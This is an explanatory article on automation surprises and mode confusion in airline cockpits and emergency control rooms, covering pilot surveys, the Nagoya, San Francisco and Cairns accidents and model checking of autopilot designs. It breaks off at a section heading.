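# Automation surprises in aviation and emergency operations, and how automated advice can be made checkable

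## How pilots and emergency staff work with automated systems

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did. For example, an airliner may fly past the point where its crew thought it would start down, or a dispatcher's screen may list an ambulance as free when it is already on a job. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, know these events best from airline cockpits, because flight recorders, accident boards and confidential reporting schemes record them there. Most end with a puzzled crew making a small correction, but a few have ended in fatal accidents.

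The same automation has also made flying safer, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by a joint committee of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers. The accident rate was then the lowest on record, and the committee attributed this in significant part to cockpit automation. Training, procedures and safety data had also improved over the same years, so automation's contribution is hard to isolate.

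### The flight deck

Four automated systems help the two pilots of a modern airliner fly it. The crew enter a route into the flight management system as a series of points with altitude and speed limits, and this computer calculates the flight path. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail so that the aircraft follows that path or holds a chosen value, such as an altitude. The autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director only displays guidance. Its marks on the pilot's main screen show how far to pitch or bank, and a pilot flying by hand follows them.

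Pilots can direct the automation at two levels. They can let the aircraft follow the plan typed into its computer, or they can dial a heading, altitude or speed into a control panel. The aircraft then holds the dialed values until the crew change them, even if the plan differs. A crew may switch between the two levels several times in one descent as air traffic controllers issue new instructions.

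Each of these ways of flying is a mode, a setting that determines how the system responds to inputs and what it controls. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a survey study, divides modes into three types according to whether they control bank, pitch or engine power. In vertical-speed mode, the system adjusts pitch to hold a chosen rate of climb or descent, and engine power to hold the airspeed. Some modes start when the pilot pushes a button, while others only arm and become active when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main screen, shows the active and armed modes as codes of two to four letters, such as "V/S" for vertical speed, but the pilot still has to know what each mode will do.

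In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener described flying with automation as involving less physical work than hand flying and more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

### The emergency room's equivalents

Emergency staff work with a looser collection of systems. Call-handling software shows call-takers scripted questions and turns the answers into a code for the incident's type and urgency. Dispatch software tracks each vehicle's position and status and proposes which one to send; some centres let it assign the vehicle outright. In power station and pipeline control rooms, an alarm panel lights up or lists a warning when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. Public-alert software sends an official's message to phones, broadcasters and sirens in a chosen area.

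Emergency systems also have modes and hidden states. An alerting program may have a test setting and a live one, so the same click has very different results depending on the setting. An alarm panel that has lost its data feed can look exactly like one with no alarms to show.

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) groups flight decks with plant control rooms and proposes studying the people, displays, alarms, procedures and automation in each as a single system that does cognitive work. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) adds a principle that is especially relevant to emergency work, which is that the more trouble there is and the faster it develops, the more information people must handle. A computer that is awkward to use therefore causes the most difficulty when staff have the least time to deal with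 it.

### Systems that act and systems that recommend

An autopilot in the wrong mode changes the flight path whether or not anyone agrees, while a proposed ambulance or a computed landing distance does harm only once a person accepts it. Following the NASA researcher Charles Billings, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made a related distinction between control automation, which directs the aircraft, and information automation, which calculates and presents information to the crew. The difference can be small, because much the same computed guidance can go to the autopilot, which flies it, or to the flight director, which shows it to a pilot.

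An operator supervising a system that acts has to notice a problem and step in while there is still time, whereas an operator given a recommendation has to judge it before acting on it, often without seeing what went into it. The Working Group cites an accident in which the pilots did not fully know the assumptions behind their onboard computer's landing-distance figure.

People can make two errors with automated advice. *Overreliance* is following advice when it is wrong, as when a dispatcher sends the proposed crew although the caller has just corrected the address. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice when it is right, as when a controller dismisses a genuine conflict warning after a morning of false ones. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in about 27 percent of the accidents that the Working Group reviewed, and lacked confidence in it in about 4 percent. These figures are only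 a rough guide to reliance because they describe pilots' attitudes rather than their behaviour. Accident files also underrepresent underreliance, since a pilot who needlessly switches off a sound autopilot and flies on by hand will rarely appear in one.

### What operators lack

Wiener (1989) found airline pilots enthusiastic about advanced aircraft but ambivalent about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Woods and Sarter later extended Wiener's list of pilots' questions about automation. The best known is "What is it doing now?" Others include why it did that, what it will do next, and "How did I get into this mode?" These questions broadly cover what an operator needs to know about any automated system: its current state, the reasons for its actions and its next step.

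Operators rely on a *mental model*, their own understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. For example, a pilot who dials in an altitude expects the aircraft to level off there. Even professionals' models have gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of pilots who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19 to 86 percent depending on the event. It fell as the automation became more complex, and flight experience made no difference.

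*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It covers the world as well as the machine. For example, a pilot sees the speed dropping, realises that the engines are at idle and expects a stall unless someone adds power.

*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator's mental model is wrong about which mode the system is in or how a mode behaves. For example, a pilot may select a higher altitude and wait for the aircraft to climb while altitude-hold mode keeps it level. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a narrower definition that covers only mistakes about which mode is active. The definition used here also covers a crew that reads the annunciator correctly but misjudges what the mode will do.

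Mode confusion often leads to surprise, but surprise has other sources. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, attribute it to an error either in the pilot's mental model of the automation or in the information going into that model. A failed sensor, for example, can surprise a pilot who understands the automation perfectly.

### How common surprises are

The best estimate of how often automation surprises pilots in routine flying comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots recalled their most recent surprise, such as a moment when they asked "What is it doing now?" or wondered how the automation had got into its present mode. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start. The pilot understood the reason but was still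 briefly surprised. De Boer and Hurts estimated an average of about three surprises per pilot per year, or roughly one per hundred flights, since the median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot would meet one serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of over eight hours.

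The Brazilian survey was modelled on the Dutch one but asked a narrower question. In June 2021, it asked 145 pilots how many mode confusions they had experienced in their last year of operations. A third answered none, and about half answered one to three. The mean was 2.01, with a 95 percent margin of error of 0.40. This mean is rough because pilots chose from ranges, and one who said that confusion happened "rarely" also selected more than 20 cases in the year. Four in five respondents flew the Boeing 737, so the result is weak evidence about other types. Both surveys relied on volunteers and their memories, and neither could count surprises that nobody noticed.

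An FAA committee, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports filed by pilots and other aviation staff with a confidential US reporting system. Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way in about 46 percent of the accidents, 60 percent of the major incidents and 38 percent of the reports. The group chose these events because they involved the systems that manage the flight path, and it warned against treating the percentages as rates for flying in general.

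Trippe and Mauro searched the same reporting system for automation-related reports from 2012 and found 234 surprises among 558 reports. In 64 percent of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially without the crew noticing. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when traffic gets heavier and controllers change their instructions. The pilots' own actions triggered 66 percent of the surprises that had an identifiable trigger, and in about half of those cases the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction.

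### Two accounts of why they happen

One explanation is a model by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, in which an individual operator who trusts a reliable system too much pays it less attention and loses situation awareness. Complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts it, but even one visible failure may sharply reduce trust. The remedy is to help people resist complacency, mainly through training.

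Rankin, Woltjer and Field offer the other explanation, which starts with sensemaking, the continuous effort to fit what one sees to what one expects. Surprise happens when the two no longer fit and the person has to form a new understanding of the situation. On this view, the problem is how the crew and the machine work together. Woods and Sarter had already noted that surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do is weak. They also found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which can leave little time to recover.

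De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare the complacency and sensemaking models. They reasoned that if the complacency model were right, a surprise should reduce trust, a colleague or a warning system should usually detect it, and pilots should blame overtrust or poor situation awareness. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent reported no change in trust and only 9 percent reported a marked fall. Of the 176 who said how the surprise was discovered, 89 percent had noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points.

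The trust result is the most persuasive of the three, although under the complacency model a failure *may* reduce trust but does not have to. The finding on discovery is weaker, because pilots can recall only the surprises they knew about. None of the Dutch pilots credited air traffic control with discovering a surprise. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, however, controllers spotted the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20 percent of cases, and they spotted it first in 63 percent of course deviations. Those reports are also a skewed sample, because a query from a controller gives pilots a good reason to file one.

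The evidence on causes is the weakest. Pilots most often chose "system malfunction", which they gave as a reason for 63 percent of events. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as misunderstanding, because certified aircraft equipment seldom breaks. That is plausible, but it is their inference, not the pilots' answer. Pilots cited overtrust or complacency 38 times. The paper reports this as 12 percent, which is its share of the 315 reasons pilots ticked, but it is 21 percent of the 180 events. The paper also gives 19 percent for lack of system knowledge, without making clear what that is a percentage of. If it is a share of events, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

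The survey's results fit the sensemaking account better than the complacency account for everyday surprises, most of which are harmless, but they do not rule out complacency in the rare surprises that end badly.

### What teaming means

If surprise is a breakdown between crew and machine, engineers need to design how the two work together. In *human-autonomy teaming*, people and automated agents work interdependently on a shared task, and each can act and inform the other. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, presented at a 2025 conference, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write that a machine teammate needs a high degree of freedom to act and decide, and of ability to read its surroundings and learn from what happens. Current systems do not reach that degree, so by this standard today's autopilot is still a tool rather than a teammate.

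Giving machines more work creates a problem well before they become teammates. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one agent carries out an activity and another answers for the outcome. Their example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode may do the flying, but the pilot remains responsible and so takes on the new task of continually checking it. Neogi and colleagues also point out that the report usually cited to show that people are bad at such checking made its claim about *passive* monitoring. How well a person monitors may depend a good deal on what the design gives that person to do and see.

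## Mode changes that crews did not expect

To monitor an autopilot, a pilot has to know which mode it is in, but the mode can change without anyone pressing a button. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, bank and pitch, according to a 2004 paper by the Boeing researchers Boorman and Mumaw that Rosenkrans quotes.

### Four ways a mode changes

The simplest mode change is one the pilot commands by pushing a button, expecting a result that can be checked on the mode annunciator. Even this kind of change can surprise the crew if the push is accidental. In one incident report that Rosenkrans cites, a first officer cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb mode. The crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

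A mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target and an armed mode becomes active. By then the crew may be busy with something else.

Protection functions change modes when the aircraft nears a limit. On the Airbus A300-600R, a function called alpha floor applies full thrust when the wing's angle to the oncoming air gets close to the angle at which it would stall.

The fourth kind of change is a side effect of some other input. In 1979 a DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg after its captain set a new speed for the autothrottle. US investigators thought the captain might have pulled the selector knob as well as turning it. A pull would have switched the autothrottle from holding engine power to holding airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed, would then have reverted to holding a rate of climb. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain a climb that the engines could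 not sustain.

Crews are most likely to miss mode changes they did not request at that moment. Side effects are the hardest to catch because the pilot has no reason to look for them. Engineers can search for them in advance by modelling the modes as a state machine, but a pilot in flight can detect them only from the annunciator and the aircraft's behaviour.

### Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei, crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on the evening of 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the approach from the flight recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The first officer was flying by hand at about 140 knots while the captain monitored.

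At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around (the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away). The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around that knob. The flight director changed to go-around mode, the annunciator showed GO AROUND, engine power rose and the aircraft levelled off. Within five seconds the captain told the first officer about the lever, and an instruction to "disengage it" followed.

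At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not determine which pilot, but thought the crew might have meant to select land mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the correct descent path. Because the flight director was still in go-around mode, the autopilots entered that mode too and began to command a climb while the first officer was still pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

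The first officer and the autopilots were now moving different parts of the tail in opposite directions. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the rear of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilots could also tilt the whole stabiliser. While the first officer's push on the wheel overrode their control of the elevators, the autopilots tilted the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabiliser movement has a much larger effect than a degree of elevator movement. At first the two inputs roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft even began to descend. The first officer seems to have tried the trim switch three times to relieve the force on the wheel, but that switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

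The captain pointed out at 20:14:30 and again at 20:14:45 that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Four seconds after the second warning, at about 700 feet, the first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser did not move. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he said. At 20:14:57, at about 570 feet and 127 knots, alpha floor applied full thrust, which pitched the nose up further.

The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft began to climb. Eight seconds later the captain gave up on landing and added power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground at about 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever.

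The captain had read the annunciator correctly, but the crew did not understand how to leave go-around mode or how the autopilots would respond to a push on the wheel. Pressing the land button does not cancel go-around mode on this aircraft. The crew first had to select a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode, and the Commission inferred that they had tried only the land button.

The Commission offered three possible reasons for the captain's repeated orders to push. The captain may not have known the autopilots were on, may have thought the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode, or may have believed a pilot could overpower the autopilots by hand. The Commission thought the captain's previous experience flying Boeing 747s could have encouraged the last belief. The A300 could have encouraged it too, because it lets pilots assist the autopilot with the control wheel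 while the aircraft is joining the approach path.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors without ranking them. Several concern the crew, including the accidental use of the lever, the continued pushing, the captain's late takeover and poor coordination. Others concern the design: the position of the lever, the lack of a direct warning about the stabiliser, and a thrust protection that made the situation worse. The Commission also found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the automation, partly because the manufacturer's manual described it unclearly.

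The last two factors concern a modification Airbus had already offered. It disconnects the autopilot when a pilot applies force to the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had not classed it as mandatory, the French authorities had not promptly ordered it, and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. Because the crew engaged the autopilots well above 400 feet, the modification would probably have disconnected them before the stabiliser moved far.

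The Commission recommended better training but concluded that routine training can only partly prepare crews for such situations. It therefore also asked for a review of the design that considered how people think under stress.

### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), describes how an attempt to descend faster ended with the autothrottle no longer controlling speed.

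A captain in training on the 777 was flying, and an experienced 777 captain on a first flight as an instructor was monitoring. A relief first officer was observing. The radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high.

The pilot flying then selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet, the altitude for a possible go-around, and the aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so the mode started a climb.

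The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb but also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

HOLD is normal in a descent using flight level change, because the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The aircraft had been descending that way about five minutes earlier. But the pilot was now controlling the nose by hand to reach the runway, so no automatic system was controlling the speed.

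*Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright) reproduces the NTSB's timeline, and *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives the speed and height at the stall warning. The heights below are approximate.

| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,500 | 169 | THR (thrust) | Flight level change becomes active |
| 11:26:33 | between 1,500 and 1,300 | between 169 and 165 | HOLD | Thrust levers reach idle |
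| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | HOLD | Descent steepens to 1,500 feet per minute |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | HOLD | Speed reaches the approach target |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | HOLD | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | HOLD | Caution alert sounds |
| 11:27:46 | 39 | 103 | THR (thrust) | Stall warning, after the instructor adds power |

The annunciator showed HOLD for about 72 seconds, and none of the three pilots recalled seeing the autothrottle's mode change. For the first 42 seconds, the crew wanted to slow to 137 knots, and a working autothrottle would also have kept the engines at idle. The crew could therefore detect the problem from the airspeed indicator only once the speed fell below the target, about 25 seconds before the alert.

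The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed even after a pilot moved the thrust levers. The instructor did not begin to suspect that it wasn't working until about 200 feet. The pilot flying had not called out the switch to flight level change mode, and the instructor was probably paying attention to the flaps at the time.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. When a 777's autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off to remove guidance marks from their screens, then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew did not follow the habit exactly, so the two switches were never off together and the autothrottle did not return to speed mode. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*,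 an investigator's presentation, notes that the 777 manuals did not mention the practice.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures by the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and started the go-around too late. It also cites the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor and says that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it inadequately. The other contributing factors are nonstandard communication, inadequate training for visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

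This division looks harsher on the crew than the investigators may have intended. Bramble, an NTSB investigator whose account the Flight Safety Foundation published, said the statement listed four human-performance deficiencies in chronological order so that others could learn from them. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA, the NTSB asked for better autothrottle training and a special review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed.

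Asiana put more weight on the design. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed or abandon the landing, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed in HOLD.

### How often pilots miss a displayed mode

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Boorman and Mumaw, who cited Boeing's own research. They wrote that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode on the annunciator. The passage that Rosenkrans quotes does not give the number of pilots or explain how the researchers measured detection. Boorman and Mumaw were also presenting a new interface to replace the existing one. The figure is reasonable evidence that pilots often miss mode changes, but it is not a precise rate, and pilots may have expected many of the changes they missed.

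Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment that provides more direct evidence of harm. Researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, while the annunciator worked normally. Eleven of the twelve pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. The sample was small and the changes were artificial, but the result shows that displaying a mode correctly does not ensure that pilots act on it.

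Pilots have reported similar cases. The captain of a Boeing 737 described flying through another aircraft's wake, after which the flight director dropped out of the mode that was holding the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

Pilots can misread the number they enter as easily as the mode. Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after descending far too steeply. Depending on the mode, the digits 33 on its control panel could mean a descent of 3,300 feet per minute or an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is only about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed. The accident report, as Rosenkrans quotes it, attributed the descent to an unintentional command by a crew who believed that the autopilot was in a different vertical mode. Confusing the two meanings of 33 would explain this,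 but that explanation is a reconstruction, because flight recorders do not capture what a pilot meant to enter.

### Pilot error or design?

These accidents could reasonably be blamed on piloting errors alone. The Asiana crew had an airspeed indicator and warning lights beside the runway, and could have seen that they were slow and low without knowing anything about autothrottle modes. The NTSB's presentation described the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. At Nagoya, the crew could have disconnected the autopilots much sooner.

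However, Lacagnina recounts that investigators found similar misunderstandings of the autothrottle among other Asiana pilots and instructors. That could still reflect poor training at one airline, but experienced 777 pilots had a name for the problem, which is a better sign that the design was at fault. Informa Markets reports that they called it the "FLCH trap", after the annunciator's abbreviation for flight level change. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour.

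After Nagoya, an FAA human factors team (1996) found that crews had difficulties with automation across aircraft types, manufacturers, airlines and regions. When many trained people make the same mistake with the same equipment, replacing or retraining one crew will not remove the cause.

A crew can still be partly responsible for an error that other crews have also made. In the Asiana crash, the design created the hazard, but the crew did not catch it in time. The pilot's false belief about the autothrottle explains why no one added power at 137 knots, but it does not fully explain why the crew let the speed fall for another 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

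### Cairns, 2025: a surprise without mode confusion

On 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 turned towards high terrain just after the first officer engaged the autopilot on a night departure from Cairns, Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) traced the turn to the flight management system.

The departure required a left turn after take-off onto a track of 030 degrees. The computer should have positioned that track according to where the turn began, but it fixed the position too early and placed the track too far out. The first officer, flying by hand, turned more tightly and came out left of the computed track. The flight director then commanded a right turn to join it.

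The crew saw this unexpected guidance, and the first officer continued the left turn. At 18:53:08, with the flight director still commanding a right turn, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which followed that guidance. The captain noticed the right turn and told the first officer to go left. Within twelve seconds of engaging the autopilot, the first officer had switched it to a mode that held a heading of 030 degrees.

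The autopilot was in the lateral navigation mode that the crew had selected and followed the computed track, as that mode is supposed to, but the track was wrong. The crew had treated the flight director's guidance as doubtful while flying by hand, but engaging the autopilot made the aircraft follow that guidance.

The crew had already forgotten to raise the landing gear, and the distraction of the unexpected guidance was one reason they took longer to notice. When the captain raised it, the aircraft was above the 235-knot limit for retracting the gear, and it reached 252 knots before the gear was fully up. The aircraft was undamaged.

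Two other recent events on the airline's Embraer 190s did involve modes. In August 2023, one aircraft descended steeply close to terrain near Alice Springs, which the ATSB attributed to the crew's mode confusion, according to FlightGlobal. In February 2025, an aircraft approaching Darwin unexpectedly reverted from its armed approach mode to basic modes. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) did not determine whether a synchronisation problem or the pilot flying had caused the change.

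A clearer mode annunciator might help with events like those two, but it would not have corrected the track at Cairns. Recorded data showed that the computer had placed the track too wide on two earlier departures by the same aircraft, and those crews had followed it. Alliance has since upgraded all its Embraer 190s to avionics that keep updating the track as the aircraft flies.

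## Finding possible mode confusion before an aircraft flies

Some mode confusion can be predicted from the automation's design. If engineers write down how an autopilot changes modes and how a pilot believes it changes modes, a computer can search for situations where the two descriptions don't match. Rushby (2002) demonstrated this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, using the example of an altitude overshoot by an airline crew in a simulator.

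### Two state machines side by side

A *state* describes a system at one moment, in as much detail as the engineer needs. An autopilot's state might consist of its active mode and whether it has an altitude armed. A *transition* is a move from one state to another, caused by an event such as a button press or the aircraft reaching an altitude. The states and transitions together make up a state machine.

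*Model checking* is an exhaustive search of such a machine. A program begins at the starting state and applies every possible event to each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. In each state it tests a condition the engineer has written. If the condition fails, the program prints the events that led to that state.

Rushby writes the autopilot and the pilot's mental model of it as two state machines, gives both the same events, and tests whether they match on whatever matters to the pilot. The mental model can be much simpler than the autopilot, because a pilot can safely ignore an intermediate mode if ignoring it never leads to a wrong prediction.

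Manufacturers usually look for such problems by having test pilots fly a simulator, but test pilots can fly only a few of the possible sequences of events. Model checking covers all of them, but it represents the pilot as a small state machine, which is a far less realistic stand-in for an airline pilot than a test pilot is. Rushby proposed model checking as an addition to simulator trials.

### "Oops, it didn't arm"

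The overshoot occurred in a NASA study in which 22 crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Palmer reported it in 1995 and used the captain's words as the paper's title.

The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain dialed in 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and selected vertical-speed mode with a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant.

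Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture, a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical-speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

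In fact the altitude had armed. The autopilot disarmed it on entering capture mode, which could level the aircraft off by itself. When the captain's input ended capture mode, nothing was left to stop the climb.

This left little time. Suppose, for illustration, that capture began at 4,200 feet and the aircraft then climbed at a steady 4,000 feet per minute, or about 67 feet per second. It would pass 5,000 feet after 12 seconds and 5,500 feet about 7.5 seconds later. If nobody intervened, it would reach 8,200 feet one minute after capture began.

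The table below simplifies Rushby's model by treating both climbing modes as "climb". The last column shows the revised design, a repair that keeps the altitude armed during capture.

| State | Event | Next state, original design | Next state, revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, nothing armed | Pilot arms the altitude | Climb, altitude armed | Climb, altitude armed |
| Climb, altitude armed | Pilot changes vertical speed | Climb, altitude armed | Climb, altitude armed |
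| Climb, altitude armed | Aircraft gets close to the altitude | Capture, nothing armed | Capture, altitude armed |
| Capture | Aircraft reaches the altitude | Hold, nothing armed | Hold, nothing armed |
| Capture | Pilot changes vertical speed | Climb, nothing armed | Climb, altitude armed |
| Climb, nothing armed | Aircraft reaches the altitude | Climb, nothing armed | Climb, nothing armed |

The pilot's mental model includes only whether the climb has a limit. Arming the altitude turns the limit on, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Neither getting close to the altitude nor changing the vertical speed affects the limit.

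The real autopilot will level off if it has an altitude armed or is already in capture mode. The two machines therefore agree when this statement holds:

*pilot expects a level-off* = (*altitude armed* OR *mode is capture*)

A sequence of three events breaks it in the original design. After the pilot arms the altitude, both sides are true. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the altitude disarms, but the right side stays true because the mode is now capture. When the pilot then changes the vertical speed, capture ends and the right side becomes false, while the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off. Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), the search program Rushby used, found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

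### Repairing the design

Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by hand. Leveson's group kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, including mode changes that the operator did not directly command. The two researchers looked for such changes in a formal description of the autopilot and found the switch to capture mode.

They proposed keeping the altitude armed until the aircraft reaches it. In the last column of the table, the same three events now end in "climb, altitude armed". The aircraft will capture the altitude and hold it, as the pilot expects.

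Rushby ran the search on the repaired design and found another disagreement. Pressing the altitude-hold button during the climb now disarmed the altitude, although in the mental model it stayed armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals and make the autopilot switch rapidly between modes. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold suspends the armed altitude without cancelling it.

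The next run showed that if a pilot pressed the arming button a second time during capture, expecting to cancel the level-off, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, and the search then found no disagreements in seven states and 41 transitions. The seven states are vertical speed, constant-airspeed climb and altitude hold, each with and without an armed altitude, plus capture with the altitude armed. Six events in each state would give 42 transitions, but the ignored button press removes one.

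This last repair is less convincing than the others. In Rushby's code, the rule that ignores the button also leaves the pilot's expectation unchanged, which assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing during capture. A real pilot who thinks of the altitude as either armed or not armed would press the button and believe that this had cancelled the level-off. Rushby noted that the best solution was not obvious and chose this one for simplicity. Rushby also did not know whether the model matched a real MD-88 autopilot, since the aim was to explain the method.

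### Displays that show too little

A pilot who knows every transition still needs to know which state the autopilot is in. The computer scientists Degani and Heymann set two conditions for an adequate interface. The operator must always be able to tell which relevant state the machine is in, and must be able to predict which relevant state it will enter next. Only relevant states count, so the display can leave out differences that do not affect the task.

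The MD-88's annunciator would fail these conditions if it showed only the active mode. "Climb, altitude armed" and "climb, nothing armed" would then look identical, although the aircraft levels off only in the first, and no training could make up for that. The real annunciator distinguished them by changing the window for armed modes from "ALT" to blank. A pilot who noticed the blank and knew the original design's transitions could have predicted the overshoot. The display was adequate for a pilot with a complete mental model, but the blank was a weak cue for one with a simpler model.

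*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives a real example of an interface that fails for everyone. One rainy night, Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour, then pressed the accelerator to keep up with faster traffic. After about ten miles at 60, he had forgotten about the cruise control and took an exit that ended at a busy intersection. As the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. Degani lost control of the car, but the intersection was empty at the time.

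The switches on this car looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and waiting for the speed to fall to 40. Releasing the accelerator could therefore have two different results, and the driver could predict which only by remembering an earlier button press. Andre and Degani argue that a display should remove the need to remember.

### Where the mental model comes from

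Engineers can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby suggests deriving one from training material, human factors experts or simple expectations about how a consistent system would behave. Engineers can also write the operating manual as a state machine and compare it with the autopilot. This would be a useful test for aircraft like the A300 and the 777, whose manuals investigators criticised after the accidents at Nagoya and San Francisco.

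Researchers have tried to model pilots' actual beliefs more accurately. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and refine them until a search finds the smallest safe one. It concludes that extracting an accurate model from an operator is still difficult. According to *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University's SODA group, ordinary state machines are too definite because people reason vaguely. The page describes using fuzzy logic instead, so that a pilot's belief that the altitude is armed could be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, Cui proposes a tool that searches such models for mode confusion.

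Rushby responds that the search looks for bad designs and does not try to prove that a design is safe. This defence is reasonable when the search finds something, because a disagreement between the design and a plausible mental model is a good reason to look at the design again, even if few pilots hold that exact model. Finding no disagreement is much weaker evidence, because the result covers only pilots whose mental model matches the one tested. Mauro and colleagues found that airline pilots vary widely in how well they can explain their automation.

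### How much a search can cover

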